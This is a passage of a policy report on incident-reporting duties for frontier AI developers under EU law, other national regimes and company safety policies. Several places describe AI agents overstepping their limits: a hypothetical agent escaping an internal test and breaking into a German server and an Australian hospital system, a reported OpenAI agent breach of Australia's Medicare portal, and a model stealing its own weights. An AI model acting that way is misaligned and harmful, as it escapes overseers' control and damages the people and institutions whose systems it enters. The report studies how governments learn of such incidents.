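According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider that does not know where the incident took place should, under the draft guidance, use the business location of the deployer, the organisation that was using the system. This helps because a company usually knows who its customers are, even when it can't tell where a fault occurred.

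The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of the incident, whether or not it has acted on the report. If the incident breached EU law that protects fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies responsible for those rights. The article's limited equivalence clause lets providers of many kinds of system report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act if other EU legislation already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. A report to California would not count, because the clause covers only EU legislation.

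A frontier developer that only supplies a model to other companies will seldom have to report under Article 73. For example, if a software company builds a recruitment tool on the developer's model, the software company is the provider of the high-risk system. After an incident involving the tool, the software company reports to the national authority, and the developer reports the model's part in the incident to the AI Office. Both reports should reach the Commission, which can compare them.

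Since the Digital Omnibus, a company that makes both the model and the high-risk system reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. The same applies to high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still receive reports on some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, for the courts, and for products such as machinery and medical devices that already have their own EU safety laws.

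The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may well not be the country where the incident happened. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland sells a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a mistake by the tool leads to a death in Germany, the AI Office has to inform the Irish authority, but the clause does not require it to inform the German one. Under the ordinary rule in Article 73, Germany would have received the report directly.

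The change simplifies notification for the developer, which no longer has to work out where an incident occurred, but it leaves the affected state dependent on the Commission's discretion. The Omnibus could easily have avoided this by requiring the AI Office to inform both countries.

### Developers outside the Union

The Act applies to companies that place a model on the Union market, wherever they have their headquarters. The Commission's FAQ defines this as making the model available in the Union for the first time, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an interface for other software. A company in California or Beijing can therefore have duties to the AI Office without an office or employees in Europe. Of the possible meanings of "country of operation", the EU has chosen the market a company serves.

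A provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Open-source developers can be exempt, but not if their model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documents for ten years, and gives the AI Office information on request. The AI Office and national authorities can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

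The representative can also file incident reports through EU SEND, but telling the representative about an incident does not fulfil the duty to tell the AI Office. The representative's location does not affect who receives a report under Article 55, since every report about a model goes to the AI Office. Location matters only under Article 75, where it can determine which member state is informed next.

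A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the Act must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Commission may therefore learn of a concealed incident from somebody other than the developer, though a representative that belongs to the developer's own corporate group is less likely to resign.

### Deadlines and content under the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code supplies the numbers. A company that signs the Code must send an initial report within:

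- 2 days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code allows later filing in "exceptional circumstances". Article 73 sets similar limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems, but no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

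The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, and the company's response. It must also include any actions the company recommends to the AI Office or national authorities. These recommendations could be very useful to a government that has never dealt with an escaped agent. But the required contents, like those of California's form, do not include which countries the incident affected.

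While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first one. It does not have to report near misses separately, but it must mention patterns of near misses that it can reasonably connect to an incident.

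The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal.

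A company that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents to the AI Office, as signatories do, because that duty comes from the Act. It must also explain to the Commission how it intends to comply without the Code. But it has not committed to the 2-to-15-day deadlines, so the Commission would have to argue in each case that a delay was "undue".

### Enforcement since August 2026

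The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model, order a recall and impose fines, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office therefore has much more power to act on a notification than the American state offices, which cannot withdraw a model from sale.

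Companies that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, two incidents with identical effects could have different legal consequences because one developer released its model a few weeks earlier.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting routes in Articles 73 and 75 will have little practical effect before those dates. For now, the article that matters to a frontier developer is Article 55, which has the least precise rule on which national authorities to notify.

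### Incidents during internal use

Many of the most worrying incidents involve models that a company is still testing, and it is uncertain whether Article 55 covers them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*, an analysis from the privacy association IAPP, also treats pre-market research as outside the Act. On this view, a developer whose unreleased agent escapes from a test does not have to report it, because the Act does not yet cover the model.

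There are also good arguments that the Act's obligations cover unreleased models. Its preamble exempts models that a company uses only for its own minor internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on this passage. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not normally create duties by itself, so it may not be enough to override the definition. The Commission's FAQ adds that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. Using an unreleased model to serve customers would probably meet that test, but it is much less clear that a laboratory experiment would, even one that goes wrong.

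Companies that signed the Code have less room to object. They promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code's preamble says includes development before release. But the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a determined signatory could argue that its promise doesn't cover an unreleased model either.

The case for reporting is strongest when an incident involves a version of a model already on sale in the Union. The Code treats a version with extra tools or fewer safeguards as the same model, and tests often use such versions. The case is weakest for an entirely new model that the company never releases in Europe. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer for the cases in between.

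### Incidents with no victim in the Union

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

Only the reference to EU law clearly requires a link to Europe. Article 55 does not limit reports to incidents inside the Union, so on its plain words a provider should tell the AI Office about the death of a person in Australia if it sells the model in Europe. A company could reply that the Act is concerned with systemic risks "at Union level", but the AI Office needs to know about the death because the model may also kill someone in the Union. There would be no obvious national authority to notify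 as well "as appropriate".

Under Article 73, a developer reports an incident to the member state where it occurred, so a report of an incident wholly outside the Union has no recipient. Under Article 75, the developer reports to the AI Office wherever the incident occurred, which is one clear advantage of naming a specific body.

The hypothetical developer's agent entered a company's server in Germany and a hospital's system in Australia. Suppose the developer has signed the Code and was testing a version of a model already on sale in Europe. If the intrusions amount to a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code requires the developer to report them to the AI Office within five days. A developer that has not signed could argue that a break-in is a serious incident under the Act only if it led to one of the listed harms. Exposing personal data on the German server might qualify as a breach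 of fundamental rights, and might require a separate notice under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The developer should probably tell Germany's market surveillance authority too, though it could defend a decision not to. Having an office in Ireland does not give Ireland a special claim to a report under Article 55. The Act does not require the Commission or the developer to tell the Australian government, but the Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

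## What do other countries require or plan?

Outside the European Union and the American states, few laws require a frontier developer to tell a government about an AI incident. Schwab and colleagues found no such binding duty in force in any non-EU jurisdiction they studied. Most reporting rules they did find apply to banks, online platforms or public bodies.

### Where no duty exists

The sample consists of the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills. They used language models to help find and classify passages, then checked the results against the original texts. If a completed search found nothing,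 they recorded this as a finding.

Eight jurisdictions imposed no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have no such duty of their own, but EU law applies there directly.

"No duty" has a narrow meaning here, because the researchers left out defence and national security rules and counted a general law only if it expressly covered AI. A developer whose AI agent broke into a Canadian company's server might still have to report the break-in under an ordinary data breach law.

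Some of the eight already have an office that could receive reports. Canada has a body that evaluates advanced models, and the United Arab Emirates has an active financial supervisor, but neither office has been given a reporting duty to administer. Switzerland has not passed its own AI statute, and an expert reviewer said this was because it relies on the EU's AI Act applying beyond the Union. The Act is a poor substitute for a Swiss law on incident reports because it does not require anyone to forward them to the Swiss government.

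### Who receives the reports

Where Schwab and colleagues did find a working reporting duty outside the EU, organisations usually report to an office that already supervised them.

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Courts that use generative AI | Another public body | Binding, with a 72-hour deadline |
| India | Organisations covered by cyber-incident reporting | CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team | Guidance, with a six-hour deadline |
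| India | Online intermediaries, such as social media platforms | The "appropriate authority" | Binding, with no deadline |
| Israel | Businesses that already report suspected money laundering | The Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority | Guidance linked to an existing legal duty |
| Japan | Public bodies that buy and use generative AI | Another part of the government | Procurement guideline |
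| South Korea | Financial companies | The financial supervisor | Voluntary guidelines, with reports due immediately |

Neutral wording can work when another law identifies the authority. In India, an intermediary must report material to the "appropriate authority" only if the material involves an offence that another statute already requires people to report, and that statute should settle which authority is appropriate. No similar rule settles which authority the EU's "as applicable" refers to.

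Israel has extended its existing system for reporting suspected money laundering to cover AI. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells businesses to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion. These reports go to the same recipient as before, and officials can identify the ones related to AI.

Very little of this applies to the companies that build the models. A British evaluation template and Australian guidance call for developers to have reporting procedures but don't specify which events should trigger them. Brazil's general AI bill would place a reporting duty on developers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years and leaves the reporting deadline to a sectoral authority. Kenya's national strategy promises a reporting channel that the government has not yet set up. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends notification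 above a certain level of severity but does not define that level.

Governments are even less likely to be told about dangerous capabilities. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale AI risks require anyone to share the results with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. In most of these jurisdictions, a developer could therefore find a serious danger while assessing a model and have no duty to tell the government.

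### Why nobody has the combined picture

No body in the sample has the job of combining reports from different developers, because every duty requires one organisation to report on what it controls. If the same weakness let agents from three companies enter hospital networks in three countries, each company could report correctly to a different office, and the pattern might go unnoticed.

The EU comes closest to solving this because all reports about models go to its AI Office, but the law does not require the office to combine them. One other provision in the sample calls for a supervisor to understand the full range of models and systems its licensees develop and use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

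Combining reports has a precedent in finance, where some rules already require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause. However, a firm can do this only for its own incidents.

Schwab and colleagues also discuss how countries with little legal power over developers could use the EU's. A country could keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office, which could then use its enforcement powers. The country would depend on the EU, and the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda. The arrangement would still be a considerable improvement for a country like Kenya, which currently has no working channel.

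### How 24 countries rate on incident reporting

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, including the United States and China, which Schwab and colleagues left out. The Conference is based in Beijing, and academics from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the project. Its researchers used public information available on 31 August 2026 to place each country in one of five tiers for incident reporting:

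- **Tier S:** The country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report, formal arrangements for passing information on, and published records of handling particular incidents. It must also either cover near misses or have responded officially to incidents listed in public databases.
- **Tier A:** The country has an official channel, a legal duty and published records of handling incidents.
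- **Tier B:** The country has at least one of a channel, a legal duty or formal sharing arrangements. It can also qualify by having both records of handling incidents and official responses to listed ones.
- **Tier C:** The country has either handled a specific incident publicly or responded officially to a listed one.
- **Tier D:** The country meets none of these conditions.

Only six of the 24 countries reached Tier S or A, one of the lowest results among the 22 topics the researchers rated.

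The ratings measure whether a reporting system exists and whether officials have used it. They are less helpful to a developer trying to work out whom to notify. A country could reach the top tier with a duty that applies only to hospitals or local companies, because the criteria do not cover whether a foreign developer must report.

The two studies also treat EU law differently. Schwab and colleagues list France and Germany as having no reporting duty of their own, while the World Internet Conference counts directly applicable EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy. By the conference's criteria, the AI Act should put all three countries in at least Tier B.

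A separate rating covers the exchange of risk information between countries. Seven of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers, and even that count may be too high. A country can qualify for Tier A by joining a multinational exercise that involves AI and issuing safety guidance with a foreign agency, even if it has no agreement to share information about real incidents.

The Conference recommends specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalating an incident, and deadlines for responding. These would be useful even without a treaty, because an official with an urgent report would know whom to call abroad. The Conference also suggests common fields for incident reports, covering the event, the systems involved, and the type and severity of the harm. Like California's form and the EU's Code, the list does not include the countries affected.

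### China

Several leading developers are based in China, so its rules matter to other countries much as American law does. Two sets of Chinese rules from 2023 require reports to the authorities, according to summaries by the Future of Life Institute.

Under China's rules on generative AI, providers must report unlawful content and misuse by users to the "relevant authorities", and must retrain or adjust the model where necessary. The rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated and altered media) are more specific, requiring providers to report illegal or harmful material to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and to "other competent departments".

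The deep synthesis rules therefore name one authority and leave the others unspecified, much as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does. A company can always start with the internet regulator, but it still has to decide which other departments have jurisdiction.

Both duties concern content, so they are of limited use for the incidents that most worry other governments. If a Chinese developer's agent entered a foreign hospital's network without producing unlawful content, neither duty would clearly apply. In 2025 China also issued general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, and these might cover some break-ins. But a report to a Chinese authority does not by itself warn the country where the hospital is.

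### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea had put binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI without EU law requiring it to.

Korea's duties apply to very few models. A model must have taken at least 10^26 operations to train and must also meet tests of technical sophistication and of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with half that computing power would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would not be covered by Korea's duties.

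The Act gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the main supervisory role and requires certain foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. The ministry therefore has someone in the country to question, and the company knows which office to deal with.

South Korea has identified a ministry and a contact person, but neither the Act nor its implementing decree requires developers to report serious incidents to the ministry or creates a channel for doing so. Schwab and colleagues note that a draft notice for operators of high-performance AI, which was open for consultation in the summer of 2026, might fill part of this gap.

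The only incident-reporting provision found so far is in South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies. It covers incidents that could grow into a risk to the wider financial system, and a company should report as soon as it is concerned that one may occur. If a developer's model failed at a bank in Seoul, the guidelines would direct the bank to tell its supervisor, but the developer would have no duty under the Act to report the failure to the ministry.

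### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues found 44 British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, more than in any other jurisdiction they sampled except the EU and Australia. Only 12 are binding. These come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

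The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has the most relevant knowledge of any government body. It has no statutory mandate and tests only models that companies agree to submit. In an evaluation template, the Institute asks companies to have procedures for reporting, but it does not require them to report anything.

A developer that wants to warn the British government voluntarily would probably contact the Institute. Its technical staff could understand a complicated report, a quality Kolt and colleagues look for in a recipient. But the Institute cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model, so it would have to persuade the developer or find another public body with suitable powers.

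The voluntary system gives the government early access to some models and lets it build expertise without waiting for Parliament. It works least well when a company has a reason to keep quiet. If a developer discovers an embarrassing failure in a model it never submitted for testing, no AI-specific law requires it to tell the Institute or any other British authority.

### Australia

On 1 April 2026, the Australian Government tabled its response to a Senate inquiry on AI, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response FED* (2026), in which it planned to keep "established laws" as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The government's *Keep Australians safe*, part of its national AI plan, cites the general crisis management framework as preparation for AI incidents. Such a framework can help officials coordinate a response once they know about an incident,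 but it does not require a developer to tell them.

The Australian government ordered a rapid review after an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

#### What the government has decided

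Australia does not yet require AI developers to report incidents, although some headlines give the opposite impression. The review recommended that the government *consider* mandatory reporting within set time limits, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. Accepting that recommendation commits the government to considering the requirement.

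Albanese went further when he spoke to reporters, presenting mandatory reporting as part of an AI bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027. This is a clear political promise, but Parliament still has to pass the law. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report based on Reuters coverage, also treats legal obligations as a later step and notes that some of the recommendations need more study first.

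National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, may provide part of the answer sooner. Albanese said they would set out how companies should notify the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of the reporting period is still unclear, as is the legal force the standards would have over a foreign developer before the bill passes.

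The duty would probably cover "misaligned behaviour", meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend, and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. This is much broader than the American state laws, which usually require a report only if someone is killed or injured. A developer might have to report an agent that entered an Australian system even if the agent did little damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian Parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, CNA reported. They acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Their support is helpful but commits them to little until the government sets the deadline and the penalties.

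#### Who would receive the reports

Neither CNA nor UA.News names the office that would receive the reports. The obvious candidate is the AI safety regulator that Albanese promised to create. It would oversee safety controls during development and deployment, evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. It would therefore have more power to act on a report than Australia's existing AI Safety Institute, which has no enforcement powers.

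However, the regulator may be the wrong place to send an urgent warning. If an AI agent is still inside a hospital's network, the hospital needs help within hours from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The law could require developers to notify both bodies, or to notify only the regulator, which would then have to alert the Directorate at once. The second option makes it easier for a foreign company to find the right recipient, but it works only if the regulator has staff on duty at night.

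24-ore reports that the government's package also includes guidance for public agencies on escalating incidents. This is sensible because a correctly addressed notice achieves little if the staff who open it don't know whom to tell next. For example, the police opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics.

#### Penalties and reach

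The review also recommended that officials consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The offence could apply to a developer that did not take reasonable measures to stop its model from acting harmfully. A company that reported an incident might then give the government evidence against itself.

Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. They should also be protected from prosecution, at least where they were careless but reported promptly. India is planning a national AI incident database with no penalties for those who report.

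The government's list of possible duties includes prompt incident reports, independent evaluations of models and published safety frameworks. It does not include a separate duty to notify the regulator of a dangerous capability, so the regulator would have to learn about one from a company's framework or from its own tests.

The bill will also need to specify what link to Australia brings a company based abroad under the duty. A duty limited to models on sale in Australia could miss cases like the one that led to the review, since CNA describes the model involved as a prototype. A duty based on harm or unauthorised access in Australia would cover them.

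The choice would matter a great deal to the hypothetical developer, whose escaped agent entered an Australian hospital's system during an internal test. No AI-specific law currently requires the developer to tell the Australian government. A law based on unauthorised access would require a report even if the developer never sold the model.

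## Which governments do developers promise to notify in their own safety policies?

A developer may promise in its safety policy to notify a government even where the law doesn't require it. These policies describe which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a policy by 2025, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

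A developer's promise to notify a government is usually only a sentence or two long, so small differences in wording matter. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each contained such a promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, contains a narrower one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no such promise from Meta or xAI, and its survey did not cover Microsoft.

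| Developer | Trigger | Recipient | Strength of the promise | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A model requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 standard | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "will notify" | Absent from version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | "policymakers" | "will" share threat findings and policy recommendations | Part of the rewritten policy |
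| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "appropriate government authorities" | "aim to share" | Small changes of wording from version 2.0; version 3.1 followed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | An incident that the company must report by law | "appropriate authorities" | "will gather relevant information" for reporting | New document |
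| Meta | No promise found in November 2025 | None | None | No later finding |
| xAI | No promise found in November 2025 | None | None | No later finding |
| Microsoft | Outside the survey | Outside the survey | Outside the survey | Outside the survey |

### What Anthropic promised the US government

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the default for all its models in 2025, included safety testing, automated detection of misuse, and security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

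Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model passed a capability threshold, even if nobody had misused the model and the new safeguards worked perfectly. It also had to send the notice when it could not rule out a dangerous ability, because the policy treated such a model as having passed the threshold.

Anthropic's notification clause set no deadline and did not specify what the notice should contain or which agency should receive it. A standards office, an intelligence agency and the department responsible for nuclear weapons could all be "relevant" to a model that helps people build a bomb. Anthropic did not promise to announce its notices, so outsiders could not easily check whether it had sent any.

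A footnote in the same policy covered models that Anthropic decided not to release. If the company kept training such a model or gave only a few customers access, it said it would "likely" share the evaluation details with a US government entity instead of publishing a summary. This is a much weaker commitment, although unreleased models are the ones a government is least likely to hear about otherwise.

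Anthropic also kept a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that worried it most, and planned to share it with the Frontier Model Forum and with "AI Safety Institutes", which several governments have set up. British officials might therefore have seen the list, but the policy promised to notify only the US government when a model needed stronger protections.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer includes a promise to notify the US government, or any other government, when a model needs stronger protections.

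Anthropic probably removed the clause in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. The change log lists no such removal for the four later versions, and its two-sentence entry for version 3.0 refers readers to a separate announcement for details.

The closest thing to a replacement concerns models that could do the work of the few specialists able to design new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways someone could use such a model, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share this material "with policymakers". "Policymakers" could mean a minister in Canberra or a legislative aide in Sacramento. The material is also closer to general advice than to a warning that a particular model has become dangerous.

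Governments can still learn a good deal from what Anthropic publishes. The company now issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises to publish a separate analysis if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, either from automated research or from the model pursuing its own harmful aims. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination. Australia can read these documents on the same day as the United States, which it could not do with a private notice to Washington.

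But the public version may leave out the details that a security agency most needs. Anthropic can redact a report to protect public safety or trade secrets, or to comply with national security restrictions. The full text goes to the company's board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (independent trustees who can elect directors), at least 200 employees and sometimes outside reviewers. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to give the full text to any government.

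Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem: one company's precautions cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors take none. This is a reasonable argument about expensive measures such as delaying a model, but a poor reason to drop a notification clause, since sending a notice costs little and gives competitors no advantage.

A more likely explanation is that the trigger had become outdated. The new policy starts from ASL-3 protections, so almost every leading model would now "require stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", and the notices would have become routine. Anthropic could have solved this by tying the notice to a higher threshold.

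In recommendations for legislators, Anthropic does propose that the law require developers to report critical safety incidents "to the government soon after they occur". This requirement would bind Anthropic only if a legislature adopted it, and it would cover incidents rather than the capabilities covered by the deleted clause.

### Google DeepMind's conditions

Google DeepMind's promise is harder to trigger. Under version 3.0 of its framework, a model must reach a critical capability level, a point at which it could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind must also assess the risk to overall public safety as both "unmitigated" and "material". Even then, it shares information only "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI".

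The biggest difference between the two clauses is the word "unmitigated" in Google DeepMind's. If Google DeepMind finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but considers its safeguards adequate, its clause does not apply. Anthropic's 2025 clause would have required a notice in the same situation. A government that relied on Google DeepMind's promise would hear only about cases where the company thought its safeguards had fallen short, which are the cases a company is most reluctant to admit.

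The verb is also weaker. A company that "will notify" breaks its promise if it stays silent, but one that "aims to share" can say that it tried or had good reasons to wait. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that version 2.0 also said the company "may" notify other external organisations, which is hardly a promise it can break, since it is free to notify them anyway.

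The wording has changed little between versions. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 in February 2025, it aimed to share "information" where this would help "the development of safe AI". Version 3.0 narrowed "information" to "relevant information" and changed the purpose to the safety of frontier AI. Both versions refer to the recipients as "appropriate government authorities" without naming them.

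Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced version 3.0 on 17 April 2026 and added a section on governance. An online review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The criticism about internal judgment also fits the notification clause in version 3.0, which lets the company decide whether the risk is serious, whether sharing would help and which authorities are appropriate.

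### OpenAI's reference to the law

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no promise by OpenAI to notify a government. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as explaining how its practices meet the new legal requirements in California and the EU.

Under the framework, OpenAI first investigates a possible safety incident and decides how severe it is. It then checks whether any law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under its voluntary commitments. If the incident is reportable, OpenAI gathers the relevant information to report to "appropriate authorities" by the legal deadline.

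The recipient is much easier to identify than Google DeepMind's, though it sounds just as vague. The law that makes an incident reportable usually specifies who must receive the report, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office. The recipient is unclear only where the law itself is vague, as with California's 24-hour rule.

OpenAI's promise adds little for countries without a reporting law. If its agent entered an Australian hospital's system and no law required a report, OpenAI would have promised only to consider whether contacting someone was advisable, so the hospital and the Australian government would depend on OpenAI's decision about whether to tell them.

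OpenAI's framework helps officials find the right part of the company. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for the Code, so a European regulator has a company inside the EU to question.

OpenAI's framework includes no promise to notify a government when a model reaches a dangerous capability. OpenAI does say that it considers feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies "where appropriate" when it assesses risks. It also said that it would work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra, a model with potentially critical hacking abilities. An agency can get better information from testing than from a written notice, but this statement covered only one model and did not specify a country.

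### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The Future of Life Institute's result for Meta and xAI is weaker evidence than a clause quoted from a policy, because researchers can overlook a sentence in a long document and a company can add one later. It still suggests that neither company had given government notification a prominent place in its policy by late 2025.

The gap matters less in Europe, where xAI and Microsoft have committed under the EU's Code to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Meta has not signed the Code, so it is bound only by the AI Act's reporting duty.

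Meta has, however, agreed to share some of this information with its competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". How they use it is unclear. A competitor could in principle learn about a dangerous capability in one of Meta's models before any government does.

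The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it has a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with "relevant government agencies" for specific risks, such as biological or cyber threats. This is the company's own account, and it does not name the agencies. Still, the protocol should mean that someone at Z.ai knows whom to contact at any hour, which none of the American clauses ensures.

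### "Home governments" in the Seoul commitments

Many of these companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The commitments refer to a company's "home government", which they too define by where the company has its headquarters.

Under the commitments, companies should take their home government's input into account, "as appropriate", when setting the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. They should also share information that is too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints. The commitments set no deadline and are not triggered by any particular incident, so they are better understood as a promise of continuing openness than as a duty to notify.

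This wording helpfully points to one government for a company that operates in many countries. OpenAI's home government is that of the United States, even if it has an Irish subsidiary and users all over the world. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, has China's government as its home government. But if an agent built by either company damaged a hospital in Kenya, the commitments would not require the company to notify Kenya's government.

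Even the headquarters rule can be hard to apply. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google, the company that signed, is based in California. Read literally, the rule makes the United States the home government, though Britain has an obvious interest in a laboratory in London. Mistral AI also signed, and its home government is France, but EU law requires it to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

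Companies already deal with more than one government. In its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic reports working with both the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on independent testing. The UK institute may therefore learn about a dangerous capability even though Anthropic is a US company. Most countries have no such testing arrangement.

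### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

A company can normally break a voluntary policy without legal consequences, but SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these commitments are legally binding, and that a developer that breaks one can face the same penalty as for failing to report an incident. If a developer promised in its framework to notify the Australian government, that promise would be enforceable in California.

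Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their voluntary policies separate from the documents that SB 53 makes binding. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a new Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the act and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

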